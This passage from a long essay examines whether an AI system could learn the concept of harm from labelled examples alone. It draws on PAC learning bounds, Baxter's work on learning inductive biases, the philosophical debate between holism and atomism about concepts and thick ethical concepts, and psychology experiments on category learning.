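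Yudkowsky has a better argument than the counting argument. He imagines training an AI on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece and then asking it about Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a public dispute. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that make her case hard played no part in producing the labels, and we can't infer from the labels how much those considerations matter. The same would be true of harm if a new technology could injure people in ways that raise new moral questions. Yudkowsky thinks people would have to settle such cases by moral argument, and he doubts they could write an adequate definition in advance. He concludes that AI developers need something beyond both labelled data and human definitions.

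He adds that even learning "smile" perfectly would not make the machine safe, because a powerful machine could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. This is a reason not to make smiles the goal, but it doesn't affect whether examples can teach what a smile is.

### How many labels a limited learner needs

Practical learners do not treat every possible function as an equally good candidate. Learning theory can say how much the restriction helps. In *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, a model that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, a learner receives random labelled cases and picks a rule that fits them from a class $H$ of candidate rules, or hypotheses. UW-Madison's *Learning Theory Part 1*, a set of lecture slides, credits this bound for a finite class to Blumer and colleagues (1987):

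$$m\;\ge\;\frac1\varepsilon\left(\ln|H|+\ln\frac1\delta\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of labelled examples, $|H|$ is the number of hypotheses in the class, and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. The largest acceptable error rate on new cases is $\varepsilon$, and $\delta$ is the largest acceptable probability that the learner's error rate exceeds $\varepsilon$.

To prove the bound, call a hypothesis bad if its error rate is greater than $\varepsilon$. The chance that a given bad hypothesis fits all $m$ examples is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them fits every example is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Requiring this to be at most $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the bound.

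In the earlier example of events with 20 features, suppose the learner considers only rules of the form "an event is harm if it has at least one of the features on this list", where the list can be any subset of the 20. There are $2^{20}$ such rules, and with $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$, about 338 examples are enough. If the learner considers every possible function instead, $|H|$ is $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ and the bound rises to about 14.5 million examples. Only 1,048,576 inputs exist, so labelling every input and looking up the answers would take fewer labels.

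These numbers of examples are sufficient, but such bounds are generally not tight, according to UW-Madison's slides. However, the slides also give a lower bound by Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), which implies that a learner that considers every function needs at least about 655,000 examples in the worst case to reach 95% accuracy with 99% confidence.

The smaller class needs few labels because it excludes so many concepts, and the right concept may be one of them. If "injury" and "consent" are two of the features, the class does not contain the injury rule. Under that rule, consent makes a harmful injury harmless, but in this class adding a feature can never make a harmful event harmless. According to lecture notes from the University of Delaware, a more restricted class protects better against overfitting (fitting accidents of the training sample) but may impose a stronger inductive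 bias.

Annotators also disagree and make mistakes, so sometimes no rule in the class fits every label. For this situation, the University of Illinois' *Lecture 24* (2025) gives the bound

$$m\;\ge\;\frac1{2\varepsilon^2}\left(\ln|H|+\ln\frac2\delta\right)$$

The class of $2^{20}$ rules now needs about 3,500 examples, and the guarantee is weaker. Every rule's error rate on the training sample will probably be within five percentage points of its error rate on new cases, but even the best rule may have a high error rate.

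A learner does not have to exclude any rules to have a bias. It can consider all of them and prefer those with short descriptions. Lecture notes from the University of Washington show that if a rule takes fewer than $b$ bits to write down and fits all $m$ examples, then with probability $1-\delta$ its error rate is at most

$$\frac{b\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

For 95% accuracy and 95% confidence, a 20-bit rule needs about 338 examples and a 1,000-bit rule needs about 13,900.

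However, the length of a rule depends on the language it is written in. "Injures the body without consent" is short in English, but a rule that picked out the same events from the pixels of a video would be enormously long. Goodman's problem recurs here, because "grue" has a shorter description than "green" in a language where "grue" is a basic word. A preference for short rules will help a learner acquire the concept of harm only if the learner's language, or whatever it uses instead, makes the right rule short.

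### Unfamiliar cases and chosen questions

The PAC bounds assume that the training and test cases come from the same distribution, as the Indian Institute of Science's *Lecture-09* points out. This can be any distribution, but the guarantee no longer holds if it changes. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story much like that of the wolves in the snow, though he says it may not be true. In the story, the US Army trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, but the network learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

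Even when the distribution stays the same, $\varepsilon$ is only an average. If painless killings make up one case in a thousand, a learner can mislabel all of them and still label 99.9% of cases correctly.

*Online learning* drops the assumption about distributions. Cases arrive one at a time from any source, even from an opponent who picks them to cause mistakes. The learner guesses each label and then finds out the correct one. If the right rule is in a finite class, the learner can guess the label given by most of the rules that have made no mistakes so far. Each wrong guess then eliminates at least half of those rules, so a learner with $2^{20}$ rules will make at most 20 mistakes, however many cases it sees. For a learner that considers every function, the limit is 1,048,576 mistakes, one for each possible input.

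This still does not guarantee when the mistakes will come, and one of them could kill someone. It also requires a person who can supply the correct label after every guess.

In *active learning*, the learner chooses which cases to ask about. With the three rules for harm, it could ask about the theft and the injection, and the two answers would identify the correct rule. With the $2^{20}$ rules about lists of features, 20 questions would be enough, one for each feature, about an event that had that feature and no other. Some of those events might be impossible or too strange for anyone to judge.

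Active learning is efficient only when each answer eliminates many rules at once. Suppose the welfare rule is correct, but the learner also considers, for every possible case, a rule that differs from it only in that case. Each answer then eliminates only one rival, so the learner has to ask about every case. To avoid this, it must already regard such exceptions as unlikely, which is again an inductive bias.

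### Learning related concepts together

In all these examples, someone chose the class of rules, the features or the language for the learner. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011) examines whether a learner could acquire a good bias from labels. With a single task, this makes little sense, because the best bias would be a class containing only the correct rule, and finding that rule is the original task.

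Baxter therefore gives the learner an *environment* of related tasks, such as distinguishing each character from all the others. The learner looks for a class of rules that works for all of them. Correcting for small rotations of the image, for example, helps with every character.

He works out the details for a neural network. Its early layers compute $k$ features that all the tasks share, and its final layer combines those features in a different way for each task. Let $W$ be the number of adjustable weights in the shared layers and $n$ the number of tasks. For a fixed accuracy and confidence, the number of examples that suffices for each task is

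$$O\!\left(k+\frac Wn\right)$$

where $O$ means "at most proportional to". Suppose that there are 20 features and 10,000 shared weights, and ignore the constant of proportionality. One task on its own then needs 10,020 examples. If the network learns 100 tasks together, each needs 120, and with 10,000 tasks each needs 21. For networks with yes-or-no features, Baxter also proves a lower bound of nearly the same form.

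For harm, this suggests training one network on separate sets of labelled cases, one set each for injury, pain, consent, ownership and harm. The examples could still be isolated, because each case would need only one label. If the shared layers learned to detect injury and consent, the network would need relatively few harm labels to learn how to combine them.

The saving depends on several conditions:

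- The tasks must have useful features in common. If there are no shared layers to train, learning the tasks together saves nothing.
- The learner starts with a family of possible classes, and one of these must contain good rules for most of the tasks. Baxter calls the choice of family the learner's *hyper-bias*. He thinks it is often far easier to choose than the bias itself, since a designer can supply a large network without knowing which features it should learn.
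- To guarantee that the features will also suit a new task, that task must come from the same environment, and the proof requires a number of training tasks proportional to $W$.

The required number of tasks may be an overestimate. Baxter reports an experiment in which features learned from 400 Japanese characters were good enough to classify about 2,600 others, even though the features had several hundred thousand parameters.

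Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee for new tasks is only an average over the environment, so the features may work badly for a particular task, and harm could be one. If Bradley is right that harm is a jumble of several notions, there may be no simple way to compute it from features that work well for injury and consent. The theory also covers only supervised learning. Baxter (2020) notes in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* that it offers little on reinforcement learning, so it does not apply directly to RLHF.

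### What the bias can consist of

Goodman's riddle and the counting arguments prove that a learner of harm needs an inductive bias. Someone who thinks labels are enough can accept this, because the bias need not consist of other concepts or stated principles. It can be a limit on the class of rules, a preference for short rules, or a feature of the training procedure. Baxter, for example, mentions stopping a network's training early, which keeps the network from using the full power of its class. People often learn a category from a handful of examples, so they must have a strong bias too, but that alone does not show what their bias consists of.

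The mathematics partly supports the view that a learner needs a network of related concepts. A rule about injury and consent is short only if the learner can represent both, and Baxter's result shows how learning such concepts together can reduce the number of labels needed for harm. But a learner without related concepts might still succeed with more labels. It is also debatable whether a feature that responds to injuries amounts to a concept of injury.

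Stated principles can rule out hypotheses, as labels do. The principle "A person can be harmed without feeling anything" would rule out the pain rule, and so would a single label on the painless injection. In the PAC bound with $\varepsilon=0.05$, a principle that eliminates half of the hypotheses reduces the number of random examples needed by about 14. A principle has a clearer advantage when it covers kinds of case that are missing from the training data. If every labelled harm happened to be painful, more random examples from the same source would never rule out the pain rule, but the principle would. A developer could also rule it out by inventing and labelling a painless case, if she thought of one.

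None of this shows which of the three rules a particular system would learn from the six labels. To find out, a developer would have to train the system and then ask it about the theft, the resuscitation and the injection. Researchers have studied this kind of question by training language models on deliberately ambiguous data.

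## Whether a concept can be held on its own: atomism, holism and thick concepts

Baxter's theorem implies that learning related concepts together can reduce the number of labels a learner needs for harm. Some philosophers, called *holists* about concepts, go further and think that no number of labels could give a learner the concept of harm alone, because having that concept partly consists in having others. *Atomists* think that a mind could in principle have only one concept. The two sides disagree about frameworks in the sense of networks of related concepts.

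### The case for holism

The argument for holism has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To have a concept, one must grasp what justifies applying it and what follows from applying it.
2. These justifications and consequences involve other concepts.
3. Therefore, nobody can have one concept without having others.

A woman's broken leg may justify the claim that someone harmed her, and that claim may imply that whoever broke it owes her help. A person who grasps both links needs some idea of injury and obligation. This conclusion is modest, and to show that each concept depends on all the others, a holist must add that grasping a concept requires grasping every one of its links.

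In *Articulating Reasons* (2000), the philosopher Robert Brandom supports the first premise by imagining a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may do this as reliably as a person. But it doesn't know that red things are coloured or that they aren't green, so Brandom thinks it responds to red things without having the concept of red. A classifier whose only outputs are "harm" and "not harm" resembles the parrot.

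A critic could answer that Brandom has only described a second skill and reserved the word "concept" for it. But in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, Wilfrid Sellars gives an example in which lacking other concepts leads to sorting mistakes too. John, a young man who works in a necktie shop, has learned colour words in the usual way, except that he has only ever looked at things in standard light. Every evening he names the colours of his ties, and anyone present agrees. After the shop gets electric lighting, John offers his neighbour Jim a tie that he calls green, but when Jim takes him outside with it, they see in daylight that it is blue.

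At first John wonders whether electricity changes the colour of ties. Then he learns to say "It is blue" in the shop, but only as an inference from what happened before. Eventually he can explain that blue things look green in this kind of light. Sellars concludes that telling colours by looking involves knowing in what circumstances to look. John must be in good light and also know that it is good, and for this he needs what Sellars calls "a whole battery of concepts".

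John learned from isolated labelled examples, and the electric light was a distribution shift. A learner whose training included ties labelled under electric light could cope with it without knowing why ties look different there. So the story gives good reason to think that other concepts help a learner notice and correct for a shift that its training left out, but not that every successful sorter needs them.

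W. V. O. Quine gave a reason to think that the links between concepts extend very far. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), he argued that we test our beliefs against experience together, not one at a time. If a patient dies after taking a drug, whether her death is evidence that the drug harmed her depends on what we believe about her illness, the dose and the accuracy of the records. Quine also denied any sharp line between statements that are true because of what words mean and statements that are true because of how the world is. Without such a line, it is hard to say which of these beliefs are part of the concept of harm and which are only about harm.

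Rane and colleagues apply another of Quine's arguments to language models. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "stage in the life of a rabbit", and everything the speaker does fits all three. Rane and colleagues infer that fluent language doesn't show that a model and a person mean the same thing. They think mutual understanding requires a shared conceptual structure.

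Holism can seem to make learning impossible. If John has to know about lighting to have the concept of green, and can find out about lighting only by noticing the colours of things, he apparently needs colour concepts before he can acquire any. Sellars answers that John can pick up habits of response one at a time over a long period, but that they give him the concept of green only when he has the rest of the battery of concepts as well. Ludwig Wittgenstein similarly remarks in *On Certainty* that when we begin to believe anything, we believe a whole system of propositions, and that "Light dawns gradually over the whole."

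A holist can therefore accept that a system might learn the concept of harm from isolated labels. She holds that the system would have to end up with other concepts as well.

### The case for atomism

Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of atomism, thought that what a concept is about depends on its connection to the world, not on its connections to other concepts. Roughly, a mental symbol means "horse" because it has a lawful relation to horses. A cow on a dark night may trigger the symbol too, but Fodor argued that the symbol doesn't therefore mean "horse or cow on a dark night", because its connection to cows depends on its connection to horses. If horses didn't trigger the symbol, cows wouldn't either, but horses would still trigger it if cows didn't.

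Other beliefs can still help to maintain the link between a concept and the things it refers to. Nobody can see a proton, for example, so physicists need theories and instruments to detect one. Fodor allows that theories help in this way, but he denies that they are part of the content of the concept of a proton.

Harm is more like a proton than a horse in that it can't always be recognised by appearance. Two deaths after the same treatment can look alike although only one was harm. A system given only the treatment and the death has no lawful link to harm, and it may need knowledge of causes to establish one. An atomist could therefore give a developer much the same practical advice as a holist, while disagreeing about what makes the result a concept of harm.

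Fodor's account also suggests what a classifier's output means when it has learned the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues' probes responded to harmful requests largely because of how the requests were phrased, just as cows trigger the horse symbol because they look like horses. On this account, the probes' output would mean something closer to "phrased like a malicious request" than "harmful", however well the probes did on familiar requests.

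In *Holism* (1992), Fodor and Ernest Lepore object that if every link counts, two people who differ in any belief connected with harm have different concepts of harm. A surgeon and her patient could not disagree about whether an operation was harmful, because they would be talking about different things. The patient could not change her mind about it either, because her new belief would involve a different concept of harm.

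Rane and colleagues accept that people sometimes talk past each other in this way, but they don't think this is normal. Their example is an Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist, who mean such different things by "motion" that neither can assess the other's claims. By contrast, if one person thinks of a sweet red apple and another of a tart green one, their concepts are still close enough for them to communicate.

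Holists can likewise say that people need similar, not identical, concepts of harm to communicate. Fodor and Lepore reply that two networks of concepts are similar only if they have some concepts in common, so holists who appeal to similarity presuppose the shared concepts they cannot explain. Methods for comparing neural networks may avoid this problem. Researchers give two systems the same cases and check whether cases that are close together in one system's representations are also close together in the other's. They don't have to decide beforehand which concepts in the two systems correspond. Rane and colleagues discuss such methods but warn that a good match doesn't guarantee that a model uses human concepts in a human way.

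### Which links would matter for harm

On an intermediate view, a few of a concept's links to other concepts are part of it, and the rest are only beliefs about the thing it refers to. Two people can then share the concept of harm while disagreeing about many harms. The difficulty is choosing which links are part of the concept. Fodor and Lepore argue that anyone who follows Quine in denying that some statements are true by meaning alone has no principled way to choose, and must treat either every link as part of the concept or none.

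A rough test of a link between harm and another concept is to ask whether someone who rejected it would be wrong about harm or talking about something else. Someone who rejected the link to *welfare* or *interest* would probably be talking about something else. If he spoke of harm to a person but thought it irrelevant whether that person's life or interests had suffered, we would suspect that he meant something else by the word. The same probably goes for *cause*, or something like it, since without it any misfortune that came after a handshake could count as harm done by the handshake. Counterfactual accounts of harm exclude such cases through a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, instead of through cause.

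It is less certain that the concept of harm depends on the concept of *consent*. Feinberg's definition needs the concept, because a person who freely accepts a setback usually isn't wronged by it, but the counterfactual comparative account doesn't. Two people who disagree about whether a boxer harms an opponent who agreed to fight seem to disagree about harm itself, not just about what the word means.

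Legal usage adds another candidate, the idea of a right. *Quantifying Harm* counts more than 29 references to "harm" or "harmful" in the European Union's proposal for its AI Act, one of which concerns harm to "the health and safety or the fundamental rights of persons". A system applying this passage would need that idea, whether or not it belongs to the everyday concept of harm.

Concepts that clearly aren't part of the concept of harm can still affect judgements about what is harmful. Rane and colleagues give the example of young children who watch an adult pour equal amounts of liquid into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and think the tall glass contains more. Such a child may object to a fair division of juice. She lacks the concept of volume, but her concept of fairness may be the same as an adult's. A system could likewise misjudge a poisoning because it didn't understand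 doses.

### Thick concepts and descriptive shape

The related concepts discussed so far have mostly been descriptive. Bernard Williams drew attention to concepts used to evaluate as well as describe, such as cruelty and courage, and introduced the term "thick" for them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains, he thought that we apply such a concept according to how the world is, and that applying it often gives someone a reason to act. "Bad" is thin by comparison, because calling something bad conveys little or nothing about what it is like.

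John McDowell has an argument that bears on whether a neutral observer could learn such a concept from examples. Suppose the concept of cruelty could be separated into a neutral description that fits all and only cruel acts and a negative attitude to whatever fits it. An outsider who didn't understand what people have against cruelty could then learn the description and identify cruel acts, including new kinds, as well as anyone else. McDowell thinks this is impossible, and concludes that the concept can't be separated in this way.

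A common explanation of the outsider's failure is that evaluative concepts are *shapeless*. This means that the things such a concept applies to share no feature that can be described in non-evaluative terms and sets them apart from everything else. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, quotes examples that philosophers use to make this plausible. Margaret Little mentions kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party. All three can be cruel, while a spinal tap is painful without being cruel, and she thinks that only the concept of cruelty unites the cruel cases. In an example from Simon Kirchin, refusing to share chocolate with a child may be cruel, but it can be kind if the aim is to protect her teeth. If someone has just hurt her feelings, sharing may be kinder.

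If harm is shapeless, a learner that represents cases only by neutral features could fit all its training labels and still have no sound basis for extending them to new cases. Stated principles might not help either. A principle that linked neutral features to harm, such as "breaking a bone is harm", would have exceptions, and perhaps no finite list of such principles could cover them all.

Jonathan Dancy and other *moral particularists* welcome this conclusion about principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the boldest defensible version of their view may be that even if there are some moral principles, rational moral judgement in no way depends on having them. Principles are then at best crutches and can even lead people into error. This does not show that cases alone are enough for teaching, because judging without principles is not the same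 as judging without related concepts. Benedict Smith, in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, warns that particularists who compare moral knowledge to perception risk a form of atomism that one could call "the Myth of the Moral Given". The phrase alludes to Sellars, who denied that experience could supply knowledge independently of other concepts. A person who claims to just see that an act is cruel may need as much background as John needed to see that a tie was blue.

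### Whether learnable concepts must have a pattern

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that evaluative concepts cannot be shapeless. They begin with how descriptive information affects our moral judgements. When we hear that someone broke a promise, we think he acted wrongly. We change our minds when we learn that he did it to save a life, and change them back when we learn that many more people died as a result.

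Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out and criticises an argument by Jackson, Pettit and Smith. People learn a concept from finitely many examples, never from every case, yet those who have seen enough games can usually tell whether something new is a game. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think the best explanation is that learners pick up a pattern in the examples and extend it to new cases. Otherwise, they say, people would be applying the same word consistently to things that share no pattern.

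The pattern need not be a single feature. Suppose some games share feature $F_1$, others share $F_2$ and the rest share $F_3$. All they have in common is the *disjunctive* property of having $F_1$, $F_2$ or $F_3$, which Jackson, Pettit and Smith count as a pattern.

They also appeal to the principle that predicates apply because of how things are. If two acts are alike in every descriptive respect, one can't be cruel and the other not. People rely on something like this when they ask a defender of abortion why she opposes infanticide. But the principle doesn't guarantee a pattern short enough to be useful to a learner, because a long enough disjunction can describe any collection. With 20 yes-or-no features, even a concept that covered half a million unrelated descriptions would have a pattern, namely the list of all of them.

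Tsu collects several rejoinders from other philosophers:

- Jay Garfield argues that people could learn a pattern only if it were short and clear, but nobody has managed to state one even for "game".
- Dancy cites the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, whose work suggests that people learn features of typical members and not features common to all. Her subjects took less time to identify a robin as a bird than a penguin.
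- John Horty's work suggests that people learn generalisations with exceptions, such as "birds fly", and learn when to set them aside.
- A follower of McDowell can say that what unites the cases is how people respond to them, and that learners come to share those responses.

Garfield's rejoinder looks weak now. Neural networks are also finite learners, and they routinely learn patterns that nobody can state, so a learnable pattern need not have a short description in any human language. The appeals to Rosch and Horty show that there may be no feature common to every bird. But closeness to a typical bird is a descriptive pattern in a loose sense, and so is a generalisation together with its exceptions. Tsu would say that admitting exceptions concedes that the concept is shapeless. This hardly matters for learning from labels, since a system can learn a pattern with exceptions if its training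 covers enough of the exceptions.

Tsu's example is jade. Jadeite and nephrite differ in structure and chemistry, yet people apply the word "jade" to both and to nothing else. He dismisses "jadeite or nephrite" as too trivial to count as a shape. But a learner could easily learn the concept from labelled stones, because it covers only two kinds. Whether a concept has a unifying shape is therefore a different question from whether labels can teach it.

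McDowell's view is the most serious challenge to the claim that labels suffice. Tsu gives the example of an elderly man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his parents. Many Chinese people would recognise this as filial piety, while a foreigner might watch several such dances, notice what they have in common, and still not see why they are pious. Learners who share a way of life already find the same things similar, outrageous or touching, and this inductive bias may let them learn from only a few examples. A system without those responses might need far more labels, or might generalise in a way that no person would.

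Jackson, Pettit and Smith could answer that human responses come from finite brains that take in descriptive information, so some finite description must determine which acts a given person would call cruel, even if it is as long as a description of her brain. McDowell would not count fitting this description as a real similarity among the acts. A machine could still in principle approximate the description from enough labels, though it would also reproduce her mistakes.

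Väyrynen doubts that the examples of cruelty and kindness show anything special about evaluation. He finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature, only the observation that no description in other terms seems to fully capture an evaluative term. The same is true of "horse", "red" and "painful", yet nobody concludes from this that examples can't teach what a horse is. His comparison removes one reason for thinking that labelled examples can't teach the concept of harm, but it doesn't show that they can, because people who learn "horse" also rely on much besides the examples.

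Nate Jackson (2016) says that particularists would face a serious objection if they could not explain how moral education is possible, and he turns to the philosopher John Dewey for an explanation.

### Whether harm is a thick concept

"Harm" sounds less evaluative than "cruel". Tsu mentions harming, alongside killing and lying, as a natural (non-moral) property that a wrong act might have. We can say without contradiction that a surgeon harmed a patient and was right to do so, but it would be odd to praise her for cruelty.

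Whether harm is a thick concept depends partly on the account of harm. On Feinberg's definition, it is clearly thick. On the counterfactual comparative account, calling something a harm does not involve judging anyone's conduct, but it does involve judging whether someone is "better off", which is an evaluation of a life. A hedonist could try to make "better off" descriptive by defining well-being as pleasure and the absence of pain, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "painful" as a plausible example of a descriptive term. People who think that friendship or knowledge is good in itself would need a different explanation of "better off", and that explanation might be evaluative.

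Even if harm is a thick concept, a description might be enough to establish that something is harmful. Philippa Foot argued that if an act causes offence by indicating lack of respect, it follows that the act is rude. Similarly, if an attack blinds someone and brings her no benefit, it might follow that the attack harmed her. Critics of Foot's argument point to terms such as "lewd". If it followed from a description of a sexual display that the display was lewd, and from its lewdness that it was bad, anyone who accepted the description would be committed to condemning the display. But people who reject the values behind the word can accept the description and refuse to condemn the display. Blindness is an easier case, since few people reject the values involved. Labels for hate speech or indecency are more likely to reflect the outlook of a particular group, so a system trained on them may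 learn that group's concept of harm.

### Writing down part of the network

A developer who thinks a system needs related concepts could try to supply them directly. *Deciding Machines* (Greenberg, 2020) starts from the opening of Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being. To obey it, a robot must already be able to recognise human beings, know how they can be injured, and identify what injures them.

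In *Machine Understanding of Harms*, Jebari and Greenberg (2026) propose to find such knowledge by analysing what they call thick harm verbs, such as "puncture", "crush" and "poison". They think these verbs encode both how a kind of harm comes about and how people evaluate it. For each verb, human analysts work out, with help from a language model, which objects, properties, mechanisms and conditions a system would need to track. The results can form the basis of a *harm ontology*, an organised description of the kinds of thing involved in harm and the relations among them.

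For "puncture", an analysis might list a pointed object, a surface it can pierce, enough force, and something behind the surface that leaks or becomes exposed. For "poison", it might list a substance, a way into the body, a dose and a living victim, and note that the effects may come hours later. English has many such verbs. The word list *2.5.3 Injure* sorts them by mechanism, with "stab" and "slice" under cutting, "punch" and "bludgeon" under hitting, and "scald" under burning. It also misplaces "club" under cutting, so someone has to check this kind of material.

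A system would learn from the analysis why a sharp object near an eye matters more than one near a table, even if no labelled case included either. But the mechanics alone don't determine whether harm occurred. A nurse who gives a vaccine punctures the skin, and a cook may puncture the film on a ready meal, so "puncture" seems to carry little evaluation of its own. To identify harm, the analysis would have to rely mostly on its contextual conditions, which would need to cover consent, benefit and what would have happened otherwise. Verbs of physical injury also help little with fraud or the loss of a legal right, though analysts could add verbs such as "defraud" and "evict".

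This method supplies a framework in two senses, both a network of related concepts and an explicit statement of that network in words. It doesn't show that a system must be given the network explicitly. A language model that can help to analyse "poison" has presumably learned many of the same connections from ordinary text.

### Systems that can only sort

A system might label every case of harm correctly, including kinds missing from its training, but be unable to explain a verdict or draw any conclusion from it. For Brandom, such a system has no concept of harm and is like an extraordinarily good parrot. Sellars would agree, unless the system also knew when its own verdicts were reliable. Fodor could credit it with the concept if its verdicts were controlled by harm itself rather than by some feature that usually accompanies harm.

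McDowell argues that no outsider could extend an evaluative concept correctly to new cases. If he is right and harm is such a concept, a system that correctly identified new cases of harm would be giving evidence that it had grasped the point of the concept, even though it couldn't put that point into words. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could explain the same success by saying that the system had learned a descriptive pattern, without supposing that it understood why harm matters.

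On the intermediate view, a system's failure to explain its verdicts does not settle whether it has the concept of harm, because the verdicts can show which connections it makes between harm and other concepts. For example, a developer could take a case of surgery that the system labels harmless, change the description so that the patient had refused the operation or had never been ill, and check whether the label changes.

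## How people learn categories and how children learn about harm

Children learn many other things while they learn what harm is, so we can't tell from ordinary childhood whether labelled examples alone would have been enough. Psychologists come closer to testing this by inventing categories. They make up a word, show people examples of what it applies to, and vary how much the learners' existing knowledge can help.

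### Categories that need little background

Suppose there are eight shapes. Each is a square or a triangle, black or white, and large or small. A learner sees one shape at a time, puts it in group 1 or group 2, and then finds out whether she was right. Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins used such problems in a study of 1961. Every division of the eight shapes into two groups of four is a version of one of six types:

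- *Type I*: one feature decides, as when all the squares go in group 1.
- *Type II*: two features decide together. Black squares and white triangles go in group 1, and white squares and black triangles in group 2.
- *Types III, IV and V*: one feature decides, with exceptions.
- *Type VI*: all three features matter equally, and a rule stated in terms of them amounts to a list of the shapes.

The original study had only six participants, so Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues (1994), in *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning*, gave two of the problems to each of 120 students. The students continued until they had sorted four consecutive sets of eight shapes without a mistake, or had reached 400 trials. Type I took them 44 trials on average, Type II took 85, and Types III to V took between 122 and 134. They made nearly twice as many errors on Type VI as on Type V, but only four of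 the 40 students who tried Type VI failed to learn it.

So people can learn a division with hardly any pattern from verdicts alone. But the students got feedback on all eight shapes many times, so they could have memorised the answers, and there was no ninth shape to test whether they could classify one they hadn't seen.

According to *prototype* theories, people form an idea of a category's average or typical member and sort new cases by how close they are to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts* notes that people acquire prototypes by a simple statistical process, much like the one classical empiricists assumed, which fits the view that labelled examples are enough. But a learner who stored only averages could not solve Type II, because each of its two groups is half squares, half black and half large, so their averages are identical. The students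 still found Type II easier than Types III to V.

Harm can have the same structure as Type II. Injecting insulin can harm someone who doesn't need it, and withholding insulin harms someone who does. In a dataset with equal numbers of all four combinations, knowing only whether insulin was injected, or only whether the patient needed it, wouldn't help predict harm.

*Exemplar* theories hold that people remember the individual cases. In the model that Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer published in 1978, the probability that a learner puts a new case $x$ in category $A$ rather than $B$ is

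$$P(A\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{a\in A}s(x,a)}{\sum_{a\in A}s(x,a)+\sum_{b\in B}s(x,b)}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the remembered members of each category. The similarity $s$ of two cases starts at 1 and is multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 for each feature on which they differ. The lower the number, the more attention the learner pays to that feature.

Suppose a learner has seen seven of the eight Type II shapes but not the small black square, which belongs in group 1. If every difference multiplies similarity by 0.2, the new shape's similarities to the three remembered members of group 1 are 0.2, 0.04 and 0.008, a total of 0.248. Its similarities to the four members of group 2 total 0.48. She chooses group 1 with a probability of 0.248/0.728, or 34%, so she will probably get it wrong. A second learner remembers the same seven shapes but ignores size and attends more closely to shape and colour.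 For her, a difference in size multiplies similarity by 1 and any other difference multiplies it by 0.1. Her totals are 1.02 for group 1 and 0.4 for group 2, so she chooses group 1 with a probability of 72%.

The two learners have identical labels and differ only in what they attend to. Attention is an inductive bias here, but a learner may be able to acquire it. Nosofsky and colleagues fitted several computer models to their students' errors, and ALCOVE fit best overall. ALCOVE is an exemplar model that adjusts its attention to each feature as it learns. Nosofsky and Johansen add that exemplar models accurately account for many results that seemed to show people forming rules.

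No theory of human categories gives isolated examples a larger role than exemplar theory, in which the learner stores only cases and their labels. But the theory assumes that the features are already given. In these experiments, the psychologists chose three features and made them easy to see, whereas no one gives a child a short list of the features that matter for harm.

### Knowledge that holds a category together

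In *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985), Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued that similarity alone cannot explain why some things form a category. Any two things have endlessly many features in common. A plum and a lawnmower both weigh less than ten tonnes, less than eleven, and so on. Similarity can explain a category only once it is clear which features count, and Murphy and Medin thought that people's theories about the world determine this. If a party guest jumps into the swimming pool with his clothes on, we may conclude that he is drunk because drunkenness would explain what he did. We can do this without remembering other drunk people who jumped into pools.

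Harm is a good case for their argument, since a broken arm, a forged will and a false rumour look nothing alike but are all harms because of their effect on someone's life. A defender of exemplar models could reply that a learner can discover which features matter by adjusting her attention, as ALCOVE does. This works only if her description of each case already includes the relevant features. If it includes only colours and shapes, adjusting her attention will not help her recognise that a will is forged.

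Pazzani (1990), in *The Influence of Prior Knowledge on Concept Acquisition*, tested how much such knowledge matters. He showed 88 students photographs of a person with a balloon. The balloon was small or large and yellow or purple, and the person was an adult or a child who was stretching it or dipping it in water. Half of the students predicted whether each page was an example of an "alpha". The others predicted whether the balloon would inflate when the person blew into it. The instructions were otherwise the same. After each guess, the student turned the page over to see the answer.

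Some students in each half had to learn the rule "small and yellow", and the rest had to learn "an adult, or stretching". The second rule makes sense for inflating balloons, because adults blow harder and stretched balloons inflate more easily. Pazzani recorded the last trial on which each student made a mistake, up to a limit of 50.

| Rule | "Alpha" | "Will it inflate?" |
|---|---|---|
| Small and yellow | 18.0 | 29.1 |
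| An adult, or stretching | 30.8 | 9.4 |

Psychologists had long known that people find "and" rules easier to learn than "or" rules, and the "alpha" students confirmed it. Students who could use what they knew about balloons found the "or" rule easier. They took 9.4 trials to learn it, while the "alpha" students took 30.8 with the same photographs and the same correct answers. Knowledge of balloons was not enough to work out the rule in advance, because it would have been just as plausible that only adults could inflate balloons, and only after stretching them. The students still needed examples to choose among the rules that their knowledge made plausible.

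Knowledge may also have slowed the students who had to learn that small yellow balloons inflate. They needed 11.1 more trials than the students who learned the same rule for "alpha", but the difference had to reach 11.8 to be statistically significant by Pazzani's test. He describes an earlier study in which Glenn Nakamura gave some learners a background theory about flowers, for instance that one kind attracts birds that are active at night and cannot see colour. The theory reduced errors for one pair of categories and increased them for another, probably because the second pair contained more flowers that contradicted it.

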